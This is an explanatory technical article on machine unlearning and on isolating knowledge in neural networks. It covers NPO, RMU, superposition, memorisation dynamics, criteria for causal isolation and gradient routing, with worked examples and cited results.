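# Isolating knowledge in neural networks so that it can be removed

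## What unlearning asks for, and what it means to isolate knowledge

Machine unlearning is the task of changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been in its training set. Interest in it began with privacy law and has since spread to copyright disputes and dangerous knowledge in large language models. The task is hard because training spreads the effect of every document over the same set of numbers, so the network keeps no separate record of each thing it has learned. Some proposals therefore change the network's design or training so that chosen knowledge ends up in a marked component (some neurons, a sub-network, or an external database) that the model's owner can later delete. Judging these proposals requires some knowledge of how networks learn and a standard for what deletion should achieve.

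### Parameters, gradients and the parts of a transformer

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters, written together as $\theta$. A language model takes in a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each possible next token. A loss function scores the result. The usual one is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ is the slope of this loss with respect to each parameter, and the training program takes a small step downhill,

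$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. It repeats this over the whole training set. An article on smallpox and an article on baking with yeast thus move many of the same parameters, and nothing in the finished $\theta$ records which article moved what.

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. In each block, attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, so a prediction after "its capital is" can use a country named two sentences before. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. In its simplest form, it computes $W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Each entry of $\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$ is a neuron, which becomes active on certain inputs and adds its own fixed vector to the output. Much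 work on removable knowledge focuses on these neurons, because earlier studies found factual recall and memorisation mostly in the MLP layers. Deleting a neuron or head, or setting it to zero, is called ablation.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller dataset. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, freezes the original weight matrix $W$ and learns only a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width of 8, the correction holds about 65,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. Anyone who has kept this correction, called an adapter, separate from $W$ can remove it later. Mixture-of-experts models also have built-in divisions. They replace a block's single MLP with several parallel ones, called experts, and a small router sends each token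 to a few of them.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) names adapters and experts as inspirations for training methods that deliberately confine knowledge to particular parts of a network. Both are separate modules, so they seem easy to remove, but a modular architecture doesn't determine what each module learns. An ordinary router learns whatever assignment of inputs to experts lowers the loss, and that objective doesn't require all the knowledge of virology to end up in one expert.

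### The retrained reference model

Let $D$ be the training set, $F$ the forget data and $R = D \setminus F$ the retained data. The standard for unlearning is the retrained reference model, which the same training procedure produces from $R$ alone. Retraining a large model for every deletion request takes far too much compute, so researchers look for methods that avoid it.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out the formal version. Training is partly random (the starting weights and the order of the data vary from run to run), so the definition compares distributions of models. Exact unlearning requires that the unlearned model $\Theta'$ have the same distribution as the retrained model $\Theta_R$. Approximate unlearning asks only that

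$$\text{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\,\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

for some chosen distance and tolerance $\tau$, where $\mathcal{L}$ stands for the distribution. The distance may compare parameters, or only behaviour on some set of prompts. A common choice comes from differential privacy: for every set of outcomes $S$, $\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta$, and the same with the two models exchanged. Small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean that an observer could hardly tell which procedure had produced the model.

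The reference model, which is retrained without the forget data, can therefore still answer some questions about that data correctly. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, use the example of a newspaper that demands the removal of one investigative article on corporate environmental violations. Unlearning should remove the names of whistleblowers that appeared only in that article and keep general knowledge of environmental regulation learned from other sources. Ghosal and colleagues also describe an intermediate class, inferred facts, which only the removed article stated but which a model retrained without it still predicts correctly.

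Even when scored word by word, a model that has successfully unlearned a fact should score above zero. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) gives the example of a model that should forget that an invented author's father was a florist and the mother a game developer. After successful unlearning, the model misses "florist", "game" and "developer" but still predicts the other six of nine tokens, because words like "was" and "a" are easy to guess. A model that refuses every question on the subject would score lower but be further from the reference.

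### Privacy, copyright and dangerous capabilities

People want unlearning for different reasons, which require removing quite different things from a model. Data-protection laws in the EU, the US and China include a right to be forgotten. When a person invokes it, the forget data are exactly the records that person wants removed. If the model never memorised them, retraining without them would change almost nothing, so leaving the model unchanged is close to correct.

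Copyright and licensing claims usually concern a whole source, such as a book, a newspaper's archive or a purchased dataset. Unlearning should then remove the passages and facts found only in that source and keep what it shares with other sources. This is more complicated for skills. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on unauthorised worked solutions to mathematics problems. After unlearning, the model might no longer reproduce any of the solutions but still solve hard problems that it could not have solved without them, in which case the data still visibly influences it. Keeping the skill is fine if a model retrained without the solutions would have it too.

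A developer who wants a model without knowledge useful for biological weapons needs to remove a whole domain, and the documents in hand are only samples of it. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, write $S$ for the examples in hand and $S^{\text{full}}$ for everything in the training set $D$ that conveys the behaviour. For privacy, the reference is a model trained on $D \setminus S$, but for a dangerous domain it is a model trained on $D \setminus S^{\text{full}}$, and usually nobody can list $S^{\text{full}}$. They cite work on corrupted training data in which methods built for a complete list of the corrupted examples failed badly when given only part of it.

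The two position papers disagree about what "unlearning" should mean. Triantafillou and colleagues would call the removal of listed examples "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for whole concepts, whereas Yoon and colleagues would keep "machine unlearning" for listed examples and call most of the rest suppression, editing or alignment. One definition can serve both purposes if $F$ is stated explicitly, as the listed records in a privacy case or the whole of $S^{\text{full}}$ for a dangerous domain. No definition settles what $F$ should include. Whether it should cover only instructions for making a weapon, or also the chemistry needed to understand them, is a matter of policy.

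The usual measure of dangerous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of four-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). To avoid publishing anything truly hazardous, Li, Pan and colleagues asked about precursors, neighbours and components of the knowledge that worried them. WMDP has no reference model retrained without the hazardous material, so researchers aim for 25%, the score expected from guessing. But a model that had learned plenty of ordinary biology and no weapons material might well beat chance by inference, and a drop to 25% would then mean that unlearning had removed too much.

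### How NPO and RMU work

Most unlearning methods fine-tune a trained model. The simplest is gradient ascent, which raises the model's loss on the data to be forgotten. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Negative Preference Optimization* why this soon makes the model produce gibberish on every subject. The loss has no upper limit, and the gradient from an example does not shrink once the model has stopped predicting it, so the parameters keep changing.

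Their remedy, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), compares the current probability of each forget answer, $p_\theta(y|x)$, with the probability $p_0(y|x)$ under the original model, and minimises

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\!\left[\log\!\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_0(y|x)}.$$

Differentiating gives the gradient-ascent update multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. The multiplier is 1 at the start, when $r = 1$. With $\beta = 1$, it falls to about 0.02 once an answer's probability is a hundredth of its original value, so further training barely lowers that probability. Developers normally add an ordinary training loss on retained data to preserve the model's other abilities. On TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 invented authors, Zhang and colleagues got reasonable results when removing half of the data, while earlier methods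 had struggled to remove a tenth.

NPO acts on output probabilities. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) acts on the activations inside the network. It fixes a random unit vector $u$ and minimises, in the form given by *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026),

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \big\| M_{\theta}(x_F) - c\,u \big\|^2 + \alpha\, \big\| M_{\theta}(x_R) - M_{\theta_0}(x_R) \big\|^2 ,$$

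where $M_\theta(x)$ is the activation at one chosen layer, $\theta_0$ is the original model, $c$ sets the length of the target and $\alpha$ weights the second term. The first term drives activations on forget text $x_F$ toward the same meaningless point. The second holds activations on retained text $x_R$ where they were. In the example of the florist and the game developer, Shkabrii and colleagues note, full success would give later layers the same input for both parents, so the model would have to answer alike for each.

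RMU comes from the WMDP paper by Li and colleagues. In one version of the paper, the method is called CUT and steers activations toward those of a "novice" instead of a random direction. CUT lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from 65.5% to 29.3% and its cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%. The model's average score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but that average includes large drops in introductory virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the removed knowledge.

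### Suppression and removal

A model's test score can fall to chance for at least two reasons. The information may be gone from the parameters, or it may still be there but newly blocked from reaching the output. Li and colleagues looked for signs of blocked information and found none. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's activations, did little better than guessing at the answers. An automated search for adversarial prompts broke the original model in under 50 steps, but still got only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500. This was reasonable evidence at the time, but it covered only a few ways of extracting knowledge, and later researchers used fine-tuning to recover much of what RMU had supposedly removed.

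In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the correct answer's probability, which estimates how much the neuron supports or inhibits that answer. If unlearning removed the knowledge, support should shrink. They tested several common methods, including NPO and RMU, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. For most methods, inhibition grew considerably more than support shrank. The neurons that carried the fact were largely intact, and other neurons now inhibited the answer. These scores are local estimates and can mislead about large changes, but the finding fits the recoveries well.

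A much smaller system shows the mechanism without any estimation. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained a network to compress 16 features into four dimensions and reconstruct them, then trained it to stop reconstructing one feature while keeping its encoder fixed. The feature disappeared from the output, but restoring a single number, the bias of that output, raised its score for distinguishing inputs with and without the feature from 0.505 to 0.815, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Fixing the encoder guaranteed that the internal representation survived, so the result shows that hiding can happen but is little evidence of how often it does. When the encoder could change at the same rate as the rest of the network, restoring the bias did not help (0.501), although flexible probes still found traces of the feature.

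The word "erasure" therefore needs checking against a paper's evidence. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) sorts unlearned models into "true erasure" and "obfuscation" by how often the model mentions the target's name and how much probability it gives that name early in an answer. Both metrics measure output, and neither measures how quickly training would bring the knowledge back. The method also stores its changes in a LoRA adapter, which is the reverse of putting knowledge in a removable component. The adapter holds the suppression while the frozen base model still holds the facts, so removing the adapter restores the original model.

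### Causal isolation as a test

Isolation is a stronger condition than unlearning, because it also concerns where the knowledge was. Write the parameters as a kept part and a removable part, $\theta = (\theta_{\text{keep}}, \theta_{\text{rem}})$. Shilov and colleagues, for example, assign some attention heads and MLP neurons in every transformer block to the forget data and set them to zero after training. In other designs $\theta_{\text{rem}}$ is an expert, an adapter or the entries of a database. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the model's output on input $x$, and $\theta_R$ the retrained reference. The component causally isolates the forget knowledge if four things hold:

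1. **Match on forget data.** After ablation the model behaves like the reference on the forget data: $f(x;\theta_{\text{keep}},0) \approx f(x;\theta_R)$ for $x$ from $F$.
2. **Match on retained data.** The same holds for $x$ from $R$.
3. **No faster return.** Under prompting, or after any number of further training steps on forget data, the ablated model regains the knowledge no faster than the reference does.
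4. **Restoration.** Putting $\theta_{\text{rem}}$ back brings the knowledge back, which shows that the component stored it and that ablation did not merely wreck something.

The sign $\approx$ has to allow for the ordinary differences between two models retrained with different random seeds. Part 3 is a comparison because any capable network can learn biology from biology texts, even if it never saw them before, so no capable network could satisfy an absolute ban. An ablated model fails if it learns biology faster than a network that never saw those texts.

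A model can produce the same outputs as one that never learned something and still relearn it faster. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model that had learned English and Korean to copy the outputs of an English-only model, until the two agreed almost perfectly on both languages. It still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A freshly initialised network trained on the same outputs had no such advantage, so the advantage came from the weights the first model kept from its original training.

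Some invented cases show how the parts differ. Suppose the forget data are all the texts about one small town, and they include the fact that its bridge dates from 1887.

A developer trains the model to reply "I don't know" whenever the town's name appears. The model now scores zero on a quiz about the town, but it fails part 1 because the reference would guess and sometimes be right. It probably also fails part 3, because it may still give the date when a question describes the bridge without naming the town.

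Suppose the removable component holds no facts about the town and works as a switch. The kept parameters encode the date, and the component passes it on to the output. Ablating the component removes the date from the output and leaves everything else working, and putting it back restores the date, so the model passes parts 1, 2 and 4. But a few steps of training build another path to the output, and the model fails part 3. Restoring the date this way is therefore evidence that the component stored it only if the date is also slow to return when the model is trained without the component.

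In another network, the component holds the facts about the town but also much of the network's knowledge of bridges. The kept parameters never had to work without the component and now depend on it, a problem known as co-adaptation. Ablation permanently removes the facts about the town but also damages the network's knowledge of civil engineering, so the model fails part 2. Alternatively, a few unlabelled articles about the town may have trained the kept parameters directly. Ablation then changes little, and the model fails part 1 immediately.

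Retraining from scratch passes parts 1 to 3 by definition but leaves no component to put back, so it is perfect unlearning without isolation. That is enough for a privacy request. For dual-use knowledge, being able to restore what was removed is also useful. Li and colleagues suggest serving an unlearned model to the public and the unrestricted one to approved users such as virology researchers. With a removable component, a single training run could supply both.

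A restoration test needs inputs that lack the feature as a control. Samanta and colleagues also tried to revive their silenced output by taking the absolute value of its hidden score. The output rose, but more on inputs that lacked the feature, and discrimination fell to 0.159, far worse than guessing. If they had tested only inputs that contained the feature, they would have counted this as a recovery. Restoring a component should likewise bring back the date of this bridge without making the model more likely to say "1887" about other bridges.

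### Why finding knowledge does not isolate it

Another approach is to look for where an ordinary model keeps a fact. Causal tracing is a well-known way to do this. A researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", then adds random noise to the subject so that the probability of "Seattle" drops sharply (from 0.923 to 0.001 in one case). The researcher then copies the clean activations back in, a few layers at a time. If restoring certain layers recovers the answer, information about it passed through those layers.

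Causal tracing identifies activations that are sufficient to restore the answer in a damaged run. Other activations may be sufficient too, and the traced location may help trigger recall of the fact rather than store it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing can still help locate where to edit a fact. For 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of rewriting the fact there. At the layer normally used for editing, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

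Rewriting a fact is a different operation from deleting it, so Hase and colleagues also tested four variants of the editing task, including erasure. Tracing results were related to editing success in only one variant, in which the editor makes the model produce the correct answer from a blurred prompt, much as tracing does. Even there, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

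## Why knowledge in ordinary networks is hard to separate

Causal tracing may have failed as a guide to editing because it is a poor search method. Alternatively, ordinary networks may not store any fact in a separate place. In that case, a better search method wouldn't help, and every deletion would either leave some of the knowledge behind or damage something else. The argument for this pessimistic view begins with how networks represent things.

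### Overlapping features

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French or mentions a dog. In a distributed representation, each feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Related features can have similar patterns, so what the network learns about one partly carries over to the other. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this point to Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who wrote in 1986 that distributed representations generalise automatically. This similarity also makes knowledge harder to remove, because a change meant for one feature partly carries over to related ones.

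Limited space makes this worse. A layer with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $m$. A network can therefore represent many more features than it has dimensions if it can tolerate some overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in small networks that compress a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it:

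$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

The column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When feature $i$ is active, it adds $W_j \cdot W_i$ to the readout of feature $j$, which is interference if the two features have nothing to do with each other. Without the ReLU, and with equally important features, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i \big(1-\|W_i\|^2\big)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} (W_i\cdot W_j)^2 .$$

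The first sum rewards representing a feature, and the second penalises every overlap. A linear network therefore never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. With the ReLU, a negative overlap adds no loss as long as only one feature is active at a time, because the ReLU sets the unwanted readout to zero.

Superposition is therefore useful when features are rare. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features to represent in two dimensions. When all the features were usually active, the network represented only two. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

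They warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Later work suggests that at least the overlap generalises. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) describes the features of modern language models as far from perpendicular. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) examined directions recovered from Gemma 2 2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters, and found that they did not become more perpendicular unless training explicitly penalised overlap.

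### Deleting one of three features

Three equally important, equally rare features in two dimensions form an equilateral triangle. Take unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1=(1,0),\quad w_2=\big(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big),\quad w_3=\big(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big).$$

Each vector has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the other two. We delete feature 1 by projecting every activation onto the line perpendicular to $w_1$, which sets the first coordinate to zero. The table gives the readouts before any ReLU.

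| Active features | Readouts of 1, 2 and 3 before deletion | Readouts after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0.75, −0.75 |
| 2 and 3 | −1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |

The edit removes feature 1, as intended, but it also reduces feature 2's readout of itself from 1 to 0.75 and strengthens its overlap with feature 3 from −0.5 to −0.75. The two remaining features point in exactly opposite directions, so when both are active they cancel, and no later layer can distinguish this from neither being active. A network trained on features 2 and 3 alone would have given each its own dimension, with no overlap. The edited network therefore performs much worse than the retrained reference model on knowledge that nobody asked to remove.

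Removing only the readout of feature 1 would leave the other two intact, but the activations would still encode feature 1, as in the network of Samanta and colleagues.

A two-dimensional example exaggerates the problem. In general, deleting a unit direction $u$ changes feature $i$'s contribution to the readout of feature $j$ by $-(w_i\cdot u)(w_j\cdot u)$, so a feature's own readout falls by the square of its overlap with $u$. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the squared overlap of two random directions averages 1/4,096, so deleting 100 perpendicular directions would reduce an unrelated feature's readout by only about 2.4%. But deleting just 50 perpendicular directions would halve the readout of a related feature that had an overlap of 0.1 with each of them. Removing one fact may therefore do little damage to other knowledge, even where removing a whole domain would do a lot.

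How much other knowledge is lost in a deletion depends on which features overlap. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that tend to occur together became perpendicular if there was room, which would protect a subject's closest neighbours. But *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that overlap between such features can help the network, because each reinforces the other's signal. This overlap produces clusters of related meanings like those in real language models. If that is usual, deletion does most harm close to its target. The large drops in introductory virology and computer security in the WMDP paper fit this pattern.

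Overlap also appears in the parameters. *GRAIL* (2025) compares the tenth of parameters with the largest gradients for data to forget with the tenth for data to keep. The shared fraction (parameters in both sets, divided by parameters in either) reached 61% within a domain and 34% between private data and copyrighted text. Two random tenths would share about 5%. This is a rough measure, since some parameters may have large gradients on almost any text. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding that attribution methods pick out mostly the same neurons for different memorised passages.

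### Repeated stories and random strings

Overlap between features doesn't by itself show that memorised text is hard to remove. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tested directly whether it is. They trained a 344-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories. The training data included 20,000 stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times each, about 16 million tokens in all. In a second version, the 100 repeated stories had strings of random tokens attached. The model could memorise both kinds of text, but only the ordinary stories resembled the rest of its training data.

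Ghosal and colleagues then looked for the responsible neurons in two ways. Pruning learns a mask that switches neurons off, and integrated gradients scores each neuron by its estimated contribution to the output. After switching off the highest-ranked neurons, they measured how far the loss rose on the repeated text, as intended, and on new stories, where a rise meant damage.

Both methods did more damage when the target was natural text. The difference was largest for integrated gradients, which removed the random strings very effectively but did poorly on the stories. A plausible explanation is that a network has to store a random string separately, because nothing it has learned about stories helps predict the string. It can mostly predict a real story from general knowledge of names, grammar and plots, so it only has to memorise small corrections.

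Part of the difference in forgetting may come from how forgetting was measured. A retrained reference model would predict the repeated stories about as well as new ones, so successful unlearning should raise the loss on repeated stories much less than the loss on random strings. But this doesn't explain the greater damage to new stories. The training mix was also unusual, since repeats made up about 39% of the stories the model saw.

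*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) gives some independent support from an image-type network. Adding more noise to the training inputs made the network memorise more of their peculiarities, and unlearning then raised its loss on the forget data faster. Tests on random strings or other odd material may therefore make unlearning look easier than it would be for an article that a newspaper wants removed.

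### Why gradient descent reuses general features

Ghosal and colleagues also proved, for a simplified network, that training does not lead to the solution that would be easiest to unlearn. The network has two linear layers, $f(x)=Wx$ with $W=W_{\text{proj}}W_{\text{fc}}$, and is trained on many examples that appear once and one that repeats.

Each input has a component in each of two perpendicular subspaces. The semantic subspace holds general features, which are enough to fit all the ordinary examples, and the memorisation subspace holds whatever identifies a particular example. In the memorisation subspace, the repeated example's component is perpendicular to every other example's, so the network could store a correction for it there without affecting anything else.

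Let $W^*$ be the smallest matrix that fits the ordinary examples, where size means the square root of the sum of squared entries. Let $\Delta$ be the change in output needed to memorise the repeated example, and $v$ that example's unit vector in the memorisation subspace. The disentangled solution is

$$W_{\text{dis}} = W^* + \Delta v^\top, \qquad \|W_{\text{dis}}\|^2 = \|W^*\|^2 + \|\Delta\|^2 .$$

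Anyone could unlearn the example perfectly by subtracting $\Delta v^\top$. The entangled alternative spreads the change over the $r$ directions that $W^*$ already uses, plus one new one. If $\sigma_i$ is the existing strength of direction $i$ and no strength grows by more than $\|\Delta\|/(r+1)$, then

$$\|W_{\text{ent}}\|^2 \le \|W^*\|^2 + \frac{2\|\Delta\|}{r+1}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i + \frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{r+1}.$$

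Squaring penalizes one large change more than many small ones. For example, if $r=9$, $\|\Delta\|=2$ and no existing strength exceeds 1/18, the disentangled solution adds 4 to the squared size of the matrix, while the entangled one adds at most 0.6.

The last step uses an earlier result that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) in this kind of network, from a particular starting point, converges to the smallest matrix that fits the data. $W_{\text{dis}}$ is not the smallest, so training does not reach it (Theorem 3.1).

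The result rules out one perfectly separated solution, but it doesn't show that entanglement is inevitable, that training reaches the fully spread solution, or how much damage unlearning would do. Ghosal and colleagues assume that solutions of both kinds exist and that the existing strengths are small. Real transformers are nonlinear, start from different conditions and usually stop training well before they reach a limit.

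Still, the theorem adds to the argument from superposition by showing that sharing can occur even when a network has room to avoid it. The network in the theorem is linear, so it has no superposition, and it has an empty subspace available for the memorised example. If real networks are similarly biased towards small weights, making them wider would not by itself separate memorised examples from general knowledge.

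### How memorisation forms during training

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout training. They found that the models did not learn the language first and memorise particular texts later. If the models had, a developer might have hoped to undo the later stage. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if the finished model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. For each model, they compared 64 such passages with 64 that it had not memorised.

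In the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss on memorised passages diverged from the loss on comparison passages within the first 1% of training, by step 256 for often-repeated passages and by step 1,000 for rare ones. By step 10,000, the model predicted over 80% of the memorised tokens correctly, almost twice the rate for the comparison passages. Its score on a test of basic grammar first levelled off at around the same time. Ghosal and colleagues saw something similar in their small model, where the loss on repeated stories and on new ones fell together.

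Eichin and colleagues then asked which updates had lowered or raised the loss on each passage. To a good approximation, an update $u$ (the amount that training subtracts from the parameters) changes the loss on passage $x$ by

$$-\nabla \ell(x)\cdot u .$$

Whether a training update strengthens or weakens the model's memory of a passage depends on whether it aligns with the passage's gradient or opposes it. For passages with more than five copies in the training data, updates from other texts weakened the memory increasingly from about step 256 onward, so the model was constantly overwriting and relearning these passages. For memorised passages with five copies or fewer, updates from other texts had almost no effect on average, which may be why a few copies were enough for the model to memorise them.

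Ghosal and colleagues derive this forgetting in a one-layer model, where $s$ training steps on other texts lower the score of the memorised next token by at least $\eta\, s\,\epsilon\, c$. Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\epsilon$ the smallest similarity between the memorised text's activations and those of the other texts, and $c$ a lower bound on the probability that the model gives any token. The more similar the texts, the faster training on one erases the memory of another. The researchers argue that in standard training, repeated forgetting and relearning spreads a memory through the network. To prevent this, they propose sink neurons, which shield part of the network from the interference.

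The Pythia measurements also show that memorisation is widespread, though it peaks in the lower layers and particularly in the MLPs. They use simulated updates at saved checkpoints because the Pythia release doesn't include the optimiser's internal state. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points to another link between memorisation and general ability. Models memorise new text most readily about 10–20% of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity earlier. This may be because a model early in training lacks the language skills needed to encode a passage word for word. If so, the model's language ability is part of what stores the passage.

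### How far the overlap goes

Some knowledge appears to overlap less than the rest, and some of the best evidence for this comes from the same Pythia study. Eichin and colleagues ranked parameters by how much they had contributed to learning the memorised passages, then set the highest-ranked ones to zero, leaving out the input embeddings. Zeroing a tiny fraction of the 1-billion-parameter model stopped it from reciting the passages and raised the loss on the comparison passages by less than 0.1. In models up to that size, disabling a single attention head was enough.

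Recall can thus depend on a bottleneck even when learning is spread through the whole network. But the bottleneck may only switch recall on or off, as in the example of the town's bridge, and Eichin and colleagues leave open how robust the edit is.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, separated memorisation from other abilities without a list of the texts to remove. Their method uses curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. A memorised passage makes the loss very sensitive in a few directions, but these differ between passages. When curvature is averaged over many texts, those directions look flat, while directions that affect the loss on many texts stay curved. Merullo and colleagues therefore kept the most curved components of the MLP weights in three layers of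 OLMo-2 7B, an open model, and deleted the flat ones.

Exact recitation of memorised training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Performance on other tasks, as a share of the original score, gives something like a scale of overlap:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the answer in a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
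| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit separates verbatim memory from reasoning quite well, but it also damages arithmetic, which it was not meant to remove. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as before, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit can't be used to remove only chosen facts, because it removes rare facts in general, whether dangerous or harmless. The model's recall of company chief executives, among the rarest kinds of fact tested, fell by 78%, while its recall of countries' largest cities hardly changed.

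Features that overlap in superposition can still be recoverable. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that if only a few features are active at once, suitable algorithms can in theory recover them from a layer whose width grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. In practice, researchers train sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

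Shi and colleagues describe one success, with a classifier that had learned to guess people's professions from their gender. A human annotator read the descriptions of 67 features recovered from a small Pythia model and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, while switching off random features had no effect. But the annotator knew to look for gender, and the trained weights still contained that cue. Sets of recovered features are also incomplete. One feature for words beginning with "s" did not activate on "short", so deleting that feature alone would have missed that word.

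Miller and colleagues tried reducing the overlap between features. They proved an upper bound on the average side effect of editing a feature, and showed that this bound shrinks as the mean squared overlap shrinks. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with a penalty on overlap, inserted it halfway through Gemma 2 2B and fine-tuned the model around it. Edits became more isolated, and scores on school mathematics problems did not fall. In one case they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", and the model solved the same problem about Aquaman. At least some of the original overlap was therefore unnecessary for this kind of task.

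Theorem 3.1 concerns ordinary training, in which every example may change every parameter, so it doesn't contradict this result. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) changed that condition with gradient routing, which lets chosen data change only chosen parameters. They trained six models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, treating biology articles as the forget data, and varied the share of training steps that used routing from none to all. More routing made the final-layer activations for biology more distinct from those for other subjects. Wybitul and colleagues then applied three ordinary unlearning methods to each whole model, rather than deleting the parameters reserved for biology, and used no information about how the model had been trained.

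For the same rise in loss on biology, RMU and a form of gradient ascent did about a quarter as much damage on retained subjects to the least entangled models as to the ordinary model. The remaining method, which pushes the weights away from their starting values while training on retained data, did only 1.3 times as much damage to the ordinary model, a difference within the uncertainty. Routing may have changed other properties of the models besides entanglement. But the data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout, so much of the damage that unlearning does to an ordinary model comes from how the model was trained.

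## Finding and removing knowledge after ordinary training

Developers trained nearly all existing models without gradient routing or anything like it, and deletion requests often concern knowledge that nobody thought to isolate beforehand. Editing a finished model doesn't require that foresight and can take very little compute. The method in *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) takes 5 to 20 minutes per run on a single GPU for models of 8 to 16 billion parameters.

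There is also reason to hope that such edits can work despite entanglement. Common methods such as NPO and RMU do little to avoid shared knowledge. They mostly damage it and then repair the damage by training on retained data. If an edit could reach only what is specific to the forget data, overlap would matter much less. Most early attempts to make such an edit tried to find the right components to change.

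### How tracing and attribution choose components

Causal tracing, as in the Space Needle example, scores an activation by how far its clean value restores the right answer when the prompt is noisy. For a fact with subject $s$, relation $r$ and answer $o$, the score of the activation $v_{t,\ell}$ at token $t$ and layer $\ell$ is

$$p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r, v_{t,\ell}) - p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r).$$

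If restoring one activation raised the probability of "Seattle" from 0.001 to 0.4, that activation's score would be 0.399. The researcher then edits the layers with the highest scores.

This takes a separate run for every activation. Attribution patching approximates all the scores at once. It multiplies each activation's change between the clean and noisy runs by the gradient of the answer's score. Other methods rank weights instead of activations. MemFlex, from *To Forget or Not?* (2024), computes one gradient for the knowledge to forget and another for the knowledge to keep, then updates only the regions where the first gradient is large and points in a different direction from the second.

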